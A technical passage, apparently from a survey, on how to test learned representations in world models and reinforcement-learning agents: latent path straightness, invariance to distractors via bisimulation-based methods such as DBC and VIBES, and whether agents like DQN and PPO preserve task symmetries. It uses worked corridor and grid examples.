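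The individual steps help to explain the high average. In the trajectory that Liu and colleagues plot, most of LeWorldModel's successive steps were closely aligned, but a few almost reversed direction. The other two models turned more often but less sharply. In a one-dimensional latent path, every cosine is either 1 or −1, so a path that reverses at 15.5 per cent of its steps still averages 0.69. LeWorldModel's paths have more than one dimension, but their average can also be high despite some reversals. A tester should therefore look at the distribution of the cosines as well as their mean.

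The models with less straight latent paths may also be more faithful to the task. A robot arm changes direction as it reaches down, lifts a cube and carries it sideways. Liu and colleagues suggest that training on the physical state makes such turns more visible in the latent steps. LeWorldModel's probe results partly fit this account. A nonlinear probe's predictions correlated at 0.999 with the cube's true position, but at only 0.164 with its true rotation about the vertical axis.

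The comparison is imperfect because Liu and colleagues took LeWorldModel's success rate from its original paper instead of running the planner themselves, and their best model trained with physical measurements that LeWorldModel never received. Still, together with *Sub-JEPA*, it makes ranking models simply by straightness hard to justify. In the same cube task, one group links its model's better planning to paths straighter than LeWorldModel's, while another group's model planned better with more crooked paths.

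*SkyJEPA* (Rao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows a similar limit in models trained to predict a quadrotor drone's flight from its recent states and motor commands. One model predicted the next physical state directly. Two others predicted latent states, learned either by reconstructing the physical state or by joint embedding, as in LeWorldModel. The straightness of the predicted paths was about −0.4 for direct prediction, 0.95 for the reconstruction model and 0.75 for the joint-embedding model.

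Direct prediction was also by far the least accurate, with an average position error of 8.80 metres. After 60 steps, its error was about 2.4 times as large when it built on its own predictions as when it received the true past states. For the joint-embedding model, the ratio was about 1.4. A clearly negative score therefore coincided with unstable predictions, perhaps because small errors keep deflecting the path.

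However, the straighter of the two latent models had larger errors. Rao and colleagues converted latent states back into physical ones using a trained probe with the basic equations of motion built in. With this probe, the average error was 1.53 metres for the straighter reconstruction model and 1.43 metres for the joint-embedding model. With an ordinary probe, the errors were 6.82 and 5.56 metres. Changing the probe therefore affected the error much more than the choice of latent model did, even though it left the latent paths unchanged. Also, when straightness is scored on predicted paths, a prediction that drifts away from the truth in a straight line gets a perfect score.

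### What straightness leaves out

An agent's path should bend when it steers. A straightening loss penalises this bend together with the unwanted curvature in A, so it can also push the model to respond less to changes of action. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, a penalty on bends generally weakened LeWorldModel's response to actions, which is consistent with this. To test whether this response matters for planning, they rescaled the differences that actions made to a trained model's predictions, without changing its weights. This changed both which plans CEM selected and how often the agent succeeded.

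Fu and Ning (2026), in *Control-Geometry Straightening for Sampling-Based Latent Planning*, argue that the latent path should turn when the actions turn. Their loss compares the angle between two actions with the angle between the latent steps that follow them:

loss = average over pairs of [cos(vₜ, vₛ) − cos(aₜ, aₛ)]²

This loss favours a straight latent path when the agent repeats an action, as ordinary straightening does, and a reversal in latent space when the agent reverses its action.

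In the corridor, the two losses rank the encoders in opposite orders. The walk from cell 2 to cell 5 uses the actions left, down and right. The room encoder's latent steps have exactly these directions, so Fu and Ning's loss is 0. The step encoder's latent steps all point the same way, so the squared errors for the three pairs of moves are 1, 1 and 4, and the loss is their mean, 2. The straightening loss, 1 − C, averages 1 for the room encoder and 0 for the step encoder. A low Fu and Ning loss means that latent steps follow the actions, but it doesn't ensure that latent distance follows the route around a wall.

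Their theory concerns the same linear model as before. If the training data covers the space well enough, and actions and latent steps have constant lengths, the loss can reach 0 only if A = I and all actions of equal size move the latent state equally far. This equal movement makes κ(B), the factor in the conditioning bound that ordinary straightening does not constrain, equal to 1. If the latent state responds three times as strongly to one direction of action as to another, κ(B)² is 9, however straight the paths are.

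Fu and Ning added each loss to LeWorldModel and planned with CEM, using 128 candidate plans per round. The success rates are in per cent:

| Task | LeWorldModel | With straightening loss | With Fu and Ning's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 89.3 | 86.7 | 92.0 |
| Cube | 63.3 | 73.3 | 76.7 |
| Two rooms | 76.7 | 97.3 | 95.3 |
| Reacher | 83.3 | 81.3 | 80.7 |

The straightening loss made the latent paths straighter in all four tasks, but planning clearly improved in only two. In PushT, LeWorldModel's paths were already quite straight and changed little. The differences of two or three points are hard to interpret because each method had only one trained model per task. Matching the actions had a clearer advantage with another planner, MPPI, which averages all candidate plans, giving better ones more weight. In PushT, MPPI succeeded in 64.0 per cent of cases with LeWorldModel, 64.7 per cent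 with straightening and 77.3 per cent with Fu and Ning's loss.

Their approach is harder to justify in Reacher, where the agent controls the torques in a two-jointed arm and the same torque can move the fingertip in different directions depending on the arm's position. Fu and Ning trained a network to predict the fingertip's movement from the action alone, and it did no better than always guessing the average. Given the arm's state as well, it explained 98 per cent of the variance. In PushT, the action alone explained 99.9 per cent of the variance in the agent's movement. Matching angles between actions therefore makes good sense in PushT, but in Reacher the angle between two torques is a poor guide to how the fingertip's movements should differ.

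Fu and Ning therefore tried a variant for Reacher that compares latent steps with changes in the arm's joint angles instead of with torques. With gradient descent as the planner, plain LeWorldModel succeeded 76.7 per cent of the time, the torque version 82.0 per cent and the joint-angle version 85.3 per cent. With CEM, the joint-angle version did slightly worse than plain LeWorldModel. Training it also requires measured joint angles, which a data set of images and actions may not include.

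## Does the latent state ignore what is irrelevant to the task?

An encoder that outputs only the time on a clock gets a perfect straightness score, although the time doesn't affect where the robot should go. Researchers detect such cases by changing a distractor, such as the clock, and measuring how much the latent state changes. Some also train encoders to be invariant to distractors and check the result with the same tests.

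### Switching the lamp while the robot stands still

The basic test is easiest in a simulator, where the tester controls everything in the image:

1. Put the robot in one cell and render the scene with the lamp on and with the lamp off.
2. Encode both images and measure the distance between their latent states.
3. Leave the lamp alone, put the robot in different cells, and measure those distances too.
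4. Compare the change caused by the lamp with the change caused by the robot.

Without the third step, an encoder could pass by shrinking all its latent states or by giving every image the same one.

Suppose we append a second number to the step encoder's output, which is 2 when the lamp is on and 0 when it is off. Switching the lamp then moves the latent state by 2. Moving the robot from one of the first five cells to another also moves the latent state by 2 on average. This lamp encoder is therefore as sensitive to the lamp as to a typical move between those cells.

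Testers can also retrieve a situation's nearest neighbours in latent space and check what they have in common. The latent state of "cell 3, lamp on" is (3, 2). Its nearest neighbours are cells 2 and 4 with the lamp on, each at a distance of 1. Cell 3 with the lamp off is at a distance of 2, as are cells 1 and 5 with the lamp on. So the nearest neighbours share the lamp's state but not the robot's cell.

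Retrieval can miss a distractor that the latent state encodes more weakly. If the second number were 0.5 when the lamp is on, the nearest neighbour of "cell 3, lamp on" would be "cell 3, lamp off". The encoder would pass the retrieval test, although a probe could still predict perfectly from the latent state whether the lamp is on.

### Training encoders on bisimulation distances

In 2021, Amy Zhang and colleagues published Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), an algorithm that trains the encoder towards this kind of invariance. It uses the on-policy bisimulation metric, which compares two situations by their rewards and by where the agent's policy leads from them. DBC takes two remembered transitions at a time and adjusts the encoder to reduce

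loss = ( ‖z₁ − z₂‖₁ − |r₁ − r₂| − γ W₂(P̂₁, P̂₂) )²

Here ‖z₁ − z₂‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences between the two latent states, and P̂₁ and P̂₂ are a learned model's predictions of the next latent states. The target is the reward difference plus the discounted distance between the predictions, and the encoder learns to place the two situations that far apart. Two images that differ only in the lamp have the same reward. If the model also predicts the same next latent states for both, the target is 0 and the encoder learns to give them the same latent state.

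The predictions are Gaussian distributions, for which the 2-Wasserstein distance W₂ has a simple formula. If μ₁ and μ₂ are the means and σ₁ and σ₂ the standard deviations in each dimension, then

W₂ = √(‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + ‖σ₁ − σ₂‖²)

Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong pointed out in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (2021) that DBC departs from the theory in three ways. It uses W₂ where the original metric uses the 1-Wasserstein distance, it measures latent distances differently on the two sides of the equation, and it replaces the true dynamics with a learned model. The existing proofs that a unique bisimulation metric exists do not cover this combination.

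Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong also explained why DBC can fail when rewards are sparse. Suppose the robot has not yet reached cell 6, so every reward it has received is 0. An encoder that maps all images to one point then has a loss of 0, because the latent distance, the reward difference and the distance between the predictions are all 0. The encoder may therefore merge cells that the agent will need to tell apart later. If that happens, the policy can't respond to the robot's position, which makes it harder to find the reward that would separate the cells again.

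Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong call the opposite failure embedding explosion. It can occur because nothing in the loss limits the size of the latent states. In a pole-balancing task with sparse rewards, DBC's latent states grew until training diverged. They prevented this by limiting the length of each latent vector to half the upper bound on bisimulation distance, which is the range of the rewards divided by 1 − γ. In the corridor this bound is 10, so each vector can have a length of at most 5, and no two can be more than 10 apart. With this limit, the agent reached the maximum return in the pole-balancing task.

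They added two training signals to prevent collapse, neither of which depends on the task's reward. The agent earns a bonus for reaching situations that its model predicts badly, which encourages exploration. It also learns to infer the action from two successive latent states, as in *Sensorimotor World Models*, so the encoder has to keep information about what the agent's actions change.

### Does the metric itself ignore distractors?

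*Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) proves that the original bisimulation metric gives a distance of 0 to two observations that differ only in a distractor. The proof follows the procedure for computing the metric, which starts with a distance of 0 for every pair of observations and updates the distances in rounds. The distractor affects neither the rewards nor how the task state changes. The two observations therefore have the same reward, and we can pair up their possible next observations so that both members of each pair share a task state. Each of these pairs has a distance of 0 from the previous round, so the distance between the original two observations remains 0 in every round.

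For the on-policy metric, which DBC approximates, the proof also requires a policy that ignores the distractor, but an optimal policy may depend on it. Suppose a robot can collect a reward of 0.9 now or 1 one step later. With γ = 0.9, both choices are worth 0.9, so a policy that takes the early reward when the lamp is on and the late one when it is off is still optimal. The on-policy distance between "lamp on" and "lamp off" is then 0.9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8, although the lamp has no effect on the task. A perfect return therefore does not guarantee that the agent, or a metric based on its policy, ignores the lamp.

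### Why a high return is only indirect evidence

Most earlier studies judged these methods by return. They placed videos behind a simulated robot, tested the agent with new videos, and treated a high return as evidence that the metric had filtered out the background. Luo and colleagues object that the methods also include other training losses and forms of normalisation, any of which could explain the result. Testing only on new videos also fails to separate coping with a distractor from generalising to an unfamiliar one.

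They therefore ran a much larger comparison on simulated control tasks. It covered five methods that train the encoder on a behavioural distance: DBC, its version with a length limit, MICo, and two later methods, SimSR and RAP. The two baselines were the soft actor-critic algorithm (SAC), on which all the agents were built, and a DeepMDP agent, which adds losses for predicting the reward and the next latent state. The agents learned 20 tasks from measured states, such as joint angles, and 14 tasks from images, with several kinds of noise:

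| Noise | What it adds to the observation |
|---|---|
| Independent Gaussian noise | 2 to 128 random numbers alongside the measured state, new at every step |
| Gaussian noise with random projection | the same kind of noise, mixed with the measured state by a fixed random matrix |
| Natural images | one grayscale or coloured photograph behind the robot throughout training |
| Natural videos | grayscale or coloured driving videos behind the robot |
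| Gaussian pixel noise | random values in every background pixel, new at every step |

In the image tasks, the background filled between 92.6 and 99.7 per cent of the pixels.

To measure invariance directly, Luo and colleagues introduced the denoising factor:

denoising factor = (N − P) / (N + P)

P is the average latent distance between a situation and a copy with the same task state but fresh noise. N is the average latent distance between two situations drawn independently from the agent's experience. The factor lies between −1 and 1, and rescaling all latent states leaves it unchanged. The computation used 16 copies and 16 independently drawn situations for each situation in the test data.

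Suppose the robot is equally often in each of the first five cells and the lamp is on half the time. Fresh noise changes the lamp half the time, and each change moves the lamp encoder's latent state by 2, so P is 1. N is 2.16, and the denoising factor is 0.37. The plain step encoder has a P of 0, so its denoising factor is 1. An encoder that outputs only the lamp has a factor of 0 because its N and P are equal.

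An encoder can score 1 and still lose information the task requires. For example, an encoder that outputs only the robot's column ignores the lamp and scores 1, but it merges cells 2 and 5, where the robot has to move in opposite directions. Because N is an average over many pairs, it can be large even when a few important pairs coincide. The denoising factor therefore needs an accompanying test of sufficiency, or at least a probe for the task state.

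The factor also depends on the policy that collects the data. If the robot never leaves cell 3, N falls to 1 for the lamp encoder and the score drops from 0.37 to 0, even though the encoder has not changed. To compare methods fairly, Luo and colleagues let one SAC agent collect data with its own encoder and trained a separate encoder on that data using only the metric's loss. The separate encoder did not affect the agent's behaviour.

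### What the large study found

SimSR had the highest return in most tasks with measured states, and also the best denoising. In a task where a robotic finger has to turn an object to a difficult target angle, SimSR's return stayed near 880 out of 1,000 when the noise's standard deviation rose from 0.2 to 8. SAC's return fell from 775 to 178 and DeepMDP's from 846 to 168.

The metric explains little of this advantage. SimSR also learns to predict its next latent state, and Luo and colleagues found that removing this loss greatly weakened it. SimSR also normalises its latent states to a length of 1. When they added layer normalisation to the encoders, which standardises the numbers within each latent state before applying a learned rescaling, DeepMDP caught up with SimSR without any metric. The table averages the returns from six of the tasks, with 32 noise dimensions and a standard deviation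 of 8:

| Method | Trains on a metric | Predicts next latent state | Return | Return with layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | no | no | 435 | 546 |
| DeepMDP | no | yes | 364 | 790 |
| DBC | yes | yes | 226 | 312 |
| DBC with length limit | yes | yes | 520 | 570 |
| MICo | yes | no | 411 | 516 |
| RAP | yes | yes | 399 | 491 |
| SimSR | yes | yes | 776 | 772 |

With separate encoders, training on a metric alone removed some noise, but training the encoder to predict the next latent state removed more. Adding a metric to the prediction loss generally didn't improve the denoising factor. MICo's factor stayed fairly low, as expected, because its distance between a situation and itself can be positive.

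RAP did best in most image tasks, but this too is weak evidence that metric learning helps. Luo and colleagues used the settings from RAP's published code, which give the angle between latent states a weight of one millionth in the distance calculation. They note that this weight almost disables metric learning. A researcher who looked only at returns could easily have credited the metric with RAP's success.

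The choice of noise also affects what a test can show. Grayscale videos, the usual choice in this literature, were hardly more difficult than a clean background for SAC and DeepMDP. SAC's return also fell little when the videos were new, so an agent can do well with grayscale videos without a metric. The drop from familiar to new backgrounds was larger with coloured videos, and Gaussian pixel noise was the hardest setting.

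Every method struggled when trained with one background photograph and tested with another. An agent that never sees the background change can treat the photograph as part of the scene, and testing with the same photograph would not reveal this. The study covers only continuous control with SAC-based agents, so the ranking of methods might change in other settings.

### Distractors that the agent can predict

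In the study's tasks with measured states, the noise was new at every step, but real distractors often last, like a lamp left on for an hour, or change slowly, like a cloud crossing the sky. Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026), in *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, tested whether this matters for DBC. They gave an agent its position in a two-dimensional maze and five dimensions of Gaussian noise, then measured how much the latent state varied with each.

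The latent state varied far less with the noise than with the position when the noise at each step was independent of earlier noise. Noise that was correlated over time influenced the latent state considerably more, although it was just as irrelevant to the task.

Bastankhah and colleagues trace the problem to DBC's learned transition model. If noise is correlated over time, the model can predict the next noise from the current noise. Two situations that differ only in their noise then get different predictions, so the loss pushes their latent states apart. The model's predictions did vary with the correlated noise, and this variation changed during training in much the same way as the variation in the latent states. This supports their explanation, but it doesn't rule out that the encoder represented the noise for another reason and that the model's predictions varied as a result.

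In the lamp encoder, switching the lamp moves the latent state by 2. If the lamp flickers at random, its current state doesn't help predict the next one, so the predictions for "lamp on" and "lamp off" are identical and DBC's target distance is 0. If the lamp instead stays as it is for a long time, the predicted next latent states are also 2 apart, and with γ = 0.9 the target is 1.8. The loss then pushes the lamp's effect down from 2 to 1.8 rather than removing it.

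Repeating this correction would eventually bring the distance to 0, the correct value for a lamp that affects neither the task nor the policy. But with γ = 0.99, which Luo and colleagues used, more than a third of the original distance would remain after 100 complete rounds, so an encoder trained to approximate the metric may be very slow to reach 0. A distractor test should therefore include persistent noise as well as flickering noise.

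Encoders that learn by inferring actions have a different weakness: they can represent noise if the policy that collected the data reacted to it. If a robot tends to move left whenever the lamp is on, for example, the lamp helps to identify its action. Bastankhah and colleagues tested AC-State, which trains an encoder to identify the first action the agent took on its way from one observation to a later one. The encoder almost ignored the noise when the policy did, and represented more of it as the policy reacted more to it.

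Their own approach uses empowerment, an objective that rewards an agent for learning skills whose outcomes are easy to tell apart. The noise carries no information about which skill the agent used, so representing it does not improve the objective. In tests with a maze, a simulated ant and a kitchen seen through a camera, the latent state varied roughly 1,000 times as much or more with features relevant to control as with the noise. The maze encoder also remained invariant to the noise when they trained it on independent noise and tested it on correlated noise.

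### Irrelevant to what?

Empowerment favours representing what the agent can influence and whatever affects that influence, regardless of reward. Under bisimulation, relevance depends on the reward. In the maze experiment, for example, when Bastankhah and colleagues rewarded the agent only for reaching a certain horizontal position, DBC's latent state became much less sensitive to the vertical position. Such an encoder may suit the current task but fail when the reward changes.

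The two standards can also conflict in the other direction. Suppose a coloured dot marks where a robot arm should reach. The arm cannot move the dot, and the dot does not affect how the arm moves, so an encoder based on empowerment may discard it. Yet the dot determines the reward, so the task depends on it. A tester therefore has to decide whether "irrelevant" means irrelevant to one reward or to anything the agent can control, because the definition can change whether an encoder passes.

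### Why sufficiency does not remove a distractor

Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, avoid learning a bisimulation distance altogether. Their method, VIBES, starts from Dreamer, a family of agents that learn a world model by reconstructing images and then train their policy inside it. VIBES drops the reconstruction and trains the encoder and world model to maximise the average of

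log p(rₜ | zₜ, aₜ) + log [ p(zₜ | zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) / q(zₜ | full history) ]

The first term is high when the latent state predicts the reward well. In the second term, the world model p predicts the new latent state from the previous latent state and action, while an adversary network q makes the same prediction from the full history of observations and actions. If the adversary predicts better, the previous latent state has probably lost information useful for this prediction, and the encoder learns to keep it.

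Freed and colleagues prove that, with ideal predictors, this objective equals a constant minus a measure of how far the encoder falls short of sufficiency. If exact sufficiency is attainable and the training data covers every history and action, the best encoder's grouping of histories is a bisimulation relation. This grouping need not merge images that differ only in a distractor, because keeping every history separate also satisfies the definition of bisimulation.

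An encoder that preserves the full history is also sufficient, so it reaches the maximum too. The lamp encoder is an example. Its step count determines the reward and the robot's next cell, and if the lamp switches with a fixed probability, only the lamp's current state helps to predict its next one. Removing the lamp would not make the encoder more sufficient, so the objective does not favor discarding distractors. Freed and colleagues conclude that the pressure to discard them has to come from limiting how much the latent state can hold.

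VIBES applies this limit, or bottleneck, by giving each latent state 50 numbers. It scales their mean vector to a length of 1 and adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each number. Encoding one more detail leaves less room to represent the others precisely. The noise also makes exact sufficiency impossible in any interesting task, because every latent state could in principle have come from any history. In practice, the loss of information can be small because the noise rarely makes two well-separated latent states look alike.

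The bottleneck is quite wide, however. By the standard formula for a noisy channel, its capacity is at most about 190 bits per time step, whereas the lamp needs only 1 bit and a label for one of 88 background scenes needs fewer than 7. The limit can't force the encoder to drop such a label, but it can make the label compete for capacity with details that improve the predictions. Freed and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not cover this part of the method, so the evidence for it must come from experiments.

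### Backgrounds and nearest neighbours in VIBES

VIBES had an average return of 701 on the Distracting Control Suite, which adds moving backgrounds, changing colours and camera motion to simulated control tasks. DreamerV3 averaged 277 and DBC 68. A version of VIBES with the same bottleneck but an image-reconstruction objective averaged 417, so the bottleneck alone does not explain VIBES's return.

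Freed and colleagues then ran the basic distractor test on Reacher, in which a two-jointed arm has to reach a target. They recorded ten trajectories and rendered each one over ten background videos. In a two-dimensional UMAP map of the latent states, the points barely moved when the background changed but clearly moved when the trajectory changed. UMAP, like t-SNE, can distort distances, so the map gives only a rough impression of how invariant the encoder is.

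Their comparison with DreamerV3 is more precise. In two robot-arm tasks, they placed a still photograph of one of 88 indoor scenes behind the robot in each episode. For each of six training runs, they encoded 5,000 frames from 50 episodes and found each frame's five nearest neighbours among frames from other episodes. They divided each latent dimension by its spread so that no dimension would dominate the distances.

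| | VIBES | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours with the same scene, lifting a cube | 8.0% | 40.9% |
| Neighbours with the same scene, turning a faucet | 5.6% | 41.0% |
| Return, lifting a cube | 562 | 607 |
| Return, turning a faucet | 757 | 851 |

An encoder that ignored the scene would score about 1.1 per cent, so VIBES still represents the background to some extent. With 50 episodes and 88 scenes, only about 43 per cent of episodes on average share their scene with another episode, so no encoder could be expected to score much above that. DreamerV3's neighbours therefore had the same scene in almost every case where this was possible, which makes the contrast with VIBES even stronger than it appears from the percentages alone.

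DreamerV3 still performed at least as well as VIBES in both tasks, though the differences in return were not statistically significant. A latent space organised by background can evidently support a good policy, perhaps because the layers that choose actions learn to ignore the background. DreamerV3 also had about three times as many parameters, and Freed and colleagues suggest that VIBES could work with fewer partly because it used less capacity to represent the backgrounds. These backgrounds were fixed during each episode. DreamerV3 did much worse on the Distracting Control Suite, where the backgrounds moved, although the colour changes and camera motion there may also have contributed.

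The nearest-neighbour queries in Reacher also showed that frames with different backgrounds were close together when the arm had the same pose relative to the target, even if one whole configuration was a rotated copy of the other. The researchers had not built in this rotation as a distractor. Rotating the arm and target together about the arm's base leaves the best joint movements unchanged, so the agent can treat the two configurations alike. Freed and colleagues take this as a sign that the encoder had learned the task's rotational symmetry. The evidence comes from a few example queries. A firmer test would rotate the same scene by known angles and compare the latent change with the change from moving the arm alone.

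## Which symmetries of the task does a trained agent's representation keep?

The rotation in Reacher leaves the best action unchanged, but many other symmetries change it. In the mirrored corridor, for example, the robot has to move right instead of left. We can treat such situations as equivalent only if we also relabel the actions, as an MDP homomorphism does.

### Merging states by relabelling actions

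A homomorphism maps the task onto a smaller, abstract task. It consists of a map σ from states to abstract states and, for each state s, a map αₛ from actions to abstract actions. Van der Pol, Worrall and colleagues (2020), in *MDP Homomorphic Networks*, give two conditions:

R̄(σ(s), αₛ(a)) = R(s, a)

P̄(σ(s′) | σ(s), αₛ(a)) = Σ P(s″ | s, a), summed over all s″ with σ(s″) = σ(s′)

The bars mark the rewards and transition probabilities of the abstract task. The first condition requires an action and its abstract version to earn the same reward. The second requires them to have the same probability of leading to each group of merged states.

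*Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (Halvagal, Lee and Chung, 2026) illustrates this with a two-by-two grid. Suppose the goal is the top-right cell. Reflecting the grid across the diagonal through the goal swaps the top-left and bottom-right cells and leaves the other two in place. It also swaps "up" with "right" and "down" with "left".

| From the top-left cell | From the bottom-right cell | Result |
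|---|---|---|
| right | up | reaches the goal |
| down | left | reaches the bottom-left cell |
| up | right | hits a wall |
| left | down | hits a wall |

Every move has a counterpart with the same result, so the two cells merge and the abstract task has three states. A table of action values for the original grid has 16 entries, one for each state-action pair. An agent that uses the reflection needs only 8.

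Bisimulation misses this symmetry because it compares the same action in both states. Moving right earns the reward from the top-left cell but hits a wall from the bottom-right one. With a reward of 1 and γ = 0.9, the bisimulation distance between these cells is 1.9, although their optimal values are equal. The lax bisimulation metric, which matches up the two states' actions first, gives a distance of 0.

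Policy symmetry is a different relation that only requires two states to share an action, so their values may differ. In the corridor, cells 1 and 2 share "left", and cells 4 and 5 share "right". A homomorphism can merge states that need different actions, but only if they have the same optimal value. It cannot merge any of these cells, because all five values in the corridor differ.

This also limits how far an agent can merge homomorphic states. If an encoder gave the top-left and bottom-right cells the same latent state, the encoder would no longer be sufficient, and the agent could not tell whether to move right or up. An agent that chooses among the original actions can give such cells similar latent states, but not identical ones.

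### Comparing similarities

Halvagal and colleagues used representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience for comparing activity across brain regions and species. It works as follows:

1. Record one layer's activations for every state.
2. Centre them by subtracting the layer's average activation vector from each.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between every pair of states.
4. Average the similarities over the symmetric pairs, and compare the result with the average over all pairs and with the untrained network.

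Without centring, most pairs would look similar because ReLU units never output negative numbers. Training can also make every pair more alike, so comparing the symmetric pairs with all pairs shows whether the symmetric ones are unusually similar. The untrained network shows how much similarity comes from the images looking alike.

The method detects invariance but can miss equivariance. Suppose an encoder outputs the robot's coordinates in the two-by-two grid. After centring, the top-left cell is at (−0.5, 0.5) and the bottom-right cell at (0.5, −0.5), so their cosine similarity is −1, compared with an average of −0.33 over all pairs. This is the worst possible score, even though the reflection only swaps the encoder's two output coordinates.

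### Two agents in the same maze

The main experiment used a maze from mouse research in which six left-or-right choices lead to the goal. Because the maze branches like a tree, Halvagal and colleagues could work out exactly which states are homomorphic. They trained a DQN agent and a PPO agent on overhead images of the maze. Both agents had the same network up to the output layers, with two convolutional layers followed by two layers of 128 units. Both learned to solve the task consistently.

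In DQN's latent space, homomorphic states were highly similar, but states that shared an optimal action were not. In PPO's, states that shared an action were highly similar, and homomorphic states were about as similar as any other pair. This difference appeared through most of the maze, and in DQN it appeared in the later layers and grew with depth in the maze.

Some homomorphic pairs also share an optimal action, so Halvagal and colleagues checked whether this overlap could explain the difference. Of all pairs, 2.4 per cent were homomorphic and 30 per cent shared an optimal action. Among the homomorphic pairs, 62 per cent also shared an optimal action, but only 5 per cent of the pairs that shared an optimal action were homomorphic.

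If a network gave pairs that share an action a similarity of 1 and all other pairs 0, homomorphic pairs would average 0.62, compared with 0.30 for all pairs. Grouping by action alone should therefore have made PPO look partly sensitive to the homomorphism, but its similarity for homomorphic pairs stayed near the average. The overlap between homomorphic pairs and pairs that share an action should thus have reduced the difference between the agents, and something besides the action must also have shaped PPO's latent states.

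DQN and PPO also learn from different data. DQN replays transitions from older policies, while PPO uses fresh experience from its current policy. To separate the effect of the data from that of the learning objective, Halvagal and colleagues trained Deep SARSA, which learns values as DQN does but from fresh experience as PPO does. They trained it, and retrained DQN and PPO, on a smaller maze with random starting positions and extra reward for progress towards the goal. Deep SARSA's latent states resembled DQN's, which suggests that the objective matters more than the source of the data.

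It is less clear that DQN learned the symmetry itself. Homomorphic states have equal values, so an encoder that stored only the value would also pass this test. Halvagal and colleagues attribute the result to DQN's good encoding of the value function, whose structure they say coincides with the homomorphism in this maze. A sharper test would compare states that have equal values but are not homomorphic, such as a dead end and a junction that are equally far from the goal but have different exits. If DQN represented those two similarly, it would be grouping states by value.

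The value explanation also fits PPO. Its policy and value function shared an encoder, and the value estimates were less accurate than DQN's. Halvagal and colleagues conclude that the policy's training signal dominated the shared layers. If so, a separate value network in a PPO agent should have latent states more like DQN's.

During training, similarity first rose across all pairs in both agents, then persisted mainly for the pairs that each objective favours. The characteristic pattern appeared before performance peaked, so it isn't just a by-product of long training after the task is solved. But this timing doesn't show that the pattern caused the improvement.

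Halvagal and colleagues also gave a language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a text description of a smaller maze and asked it to navigate. States that shared an optimal action had similar activations in all six prompt formats they tried. Homomorphic states had clearly more similar activations than states at the same depth only when the prompt drew the maze as a tree. This extra similarity largely disappeared when the prompt gave a shuffled list of connections, although the list contained the same information. Which symmetries a representation keeps can therefore depend on how the task is presented as well as on the training objective.

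### Weaker signals outside the maze

CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole, has a left-right symmetry, and Pong has a top-bottom one. Neither has a tractable exact reduction, so Halvagal and colleagues compared mirror-image pairs of states, which are only some of the equivalent pairs. They also had no optimal policy, so they grouped states by the action the trained agent chose.

In CartPole, both agents' latent states were similar when the action was the same and negatively correlated when the actions were opposite. Only DQN also represented mirrored states as more similar than random pairs. In Pong, DQN's latent states for mirrored screens were only slightly more similar than average, and PPO grouped screens by action only in the last layers. These tasks therefore only partly reproduce the contrast seen in the maze. Halvagal and colleagues suggest that convolutional layers, which process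 small patches, may make it hard to represent a symmetry of the whole screen.

They then tested whether the difference affects transfer between Atari games. Each agent trained on one game for 10 million steps, received new output layers, and continued training on another game. The table gives the return at the end of training on the second game, without and with the earlier training, averaged over three random seeds.

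| First game | Second game | DQN | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Breakout | 4.15 → 4.90 | 5.13 → 4.73 |
| Space Invaders | Breakout | 4.15 → 5.45 | 5.13 → 5.06 |
| Breakout | Pong | 11.78 → 12.69 | 2.12 → −1.67 |
| Space Invaders | Pong | 11.78 → 5.89 | 2.12 → −2.05 |
| Breakout | Space Invaders | 19.27 → 19.29 | 15.72 → 15.17 |
| Pong | Space Invaders | 19.27 → 20.17 | 15.72 → 16.82 |

DQN improved in five of the six cases and PPO in one. Only one of DQN's gains, from Space Invaders to Breakout, was larger than the standard deviation of its baseline. DQN's largest change was a loss, from Space Invaders to Pong. Halvagal and colleagues point out that the symmetry changes direction between these two games, from vertical to horizontal. But they also class Breakout as vertical, and DQN's return in Pong rose slightly after training on Breakout. When they trained agents on the first game for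 200 million steps, with a single seed, transfer was neutral or negative.

The paper describes the link between homomorphic structure and transfer as a correlation. DQN and PPO differ in many ways that could affect transfer. A causal test would add a training loss that makes PPO's latent states symmetric and check whether its transfer improves. The paper acknowledges that its similarity analysis used only cosine similarity and assumes that each observation corresponds to one state. The method would need to be extended for agents that have memory or plan with a world model.

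### Fitting one map for all situations

A stricter test asks whether a symmetry changes every latent state in the same simple way. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, introduced it for image recognition. The tester chooses a change g, such as a mirror reflection, encodes many images before and after it, and finds a matrix A and vector b that minimise

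average of ‖φ(g·x) − (A φ(x) + b)‖² + a penalty on A

The test measures the fitted map's error on images not used for fitting. For the corridor's room encoder, mirroring replaces (x, y) with (2 − x, y), so a single A and b fit every cell exactly. Invariance is the special case in which A is the identity matrix and b is zero. Comparing the fitted map with this "no change" map therefore shows which of the two properties the encoder has.

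The map has to be simple because some map always exists if the encoder loses no information, since one can decode the latent state into an image, transform the image and encode it again. Even a linear map can be too flexible. For the corridor encoder with one output per cell, any reshuffling of the cells is linear, including those that are not symmetries of the task. A map fitted on some of the cells could not predict what happens to the rest, so testing on held-out situations would show that the map is too flexible.

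Lenc and Vedaldi had a similar problem with ordinary image features. Their map had about a million weights and was trained on 1,000 images, and without a penalty it overfitted badly. Penalties that left most weights at zero worked much better. A tester should also divide the error by the variance of the latent states, so that a collapsed encoder doesn't pass.

A good linear fit can arise in different ways. *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?* (2023) distinguishes features that do not change from groups of features that change together. For example, an agent might have one unit that responds to a ball on the left and another that responds to a ball on the right, so mirroring would swap their activations.

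The Lie derivative tests small changes instead of large ones. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, turn an image by a tiny angle t, apply the network, and undo the turn in the output:

Lie derivative = d/dt [ T₋ₜ f(gₜ·x) ] at t = 0

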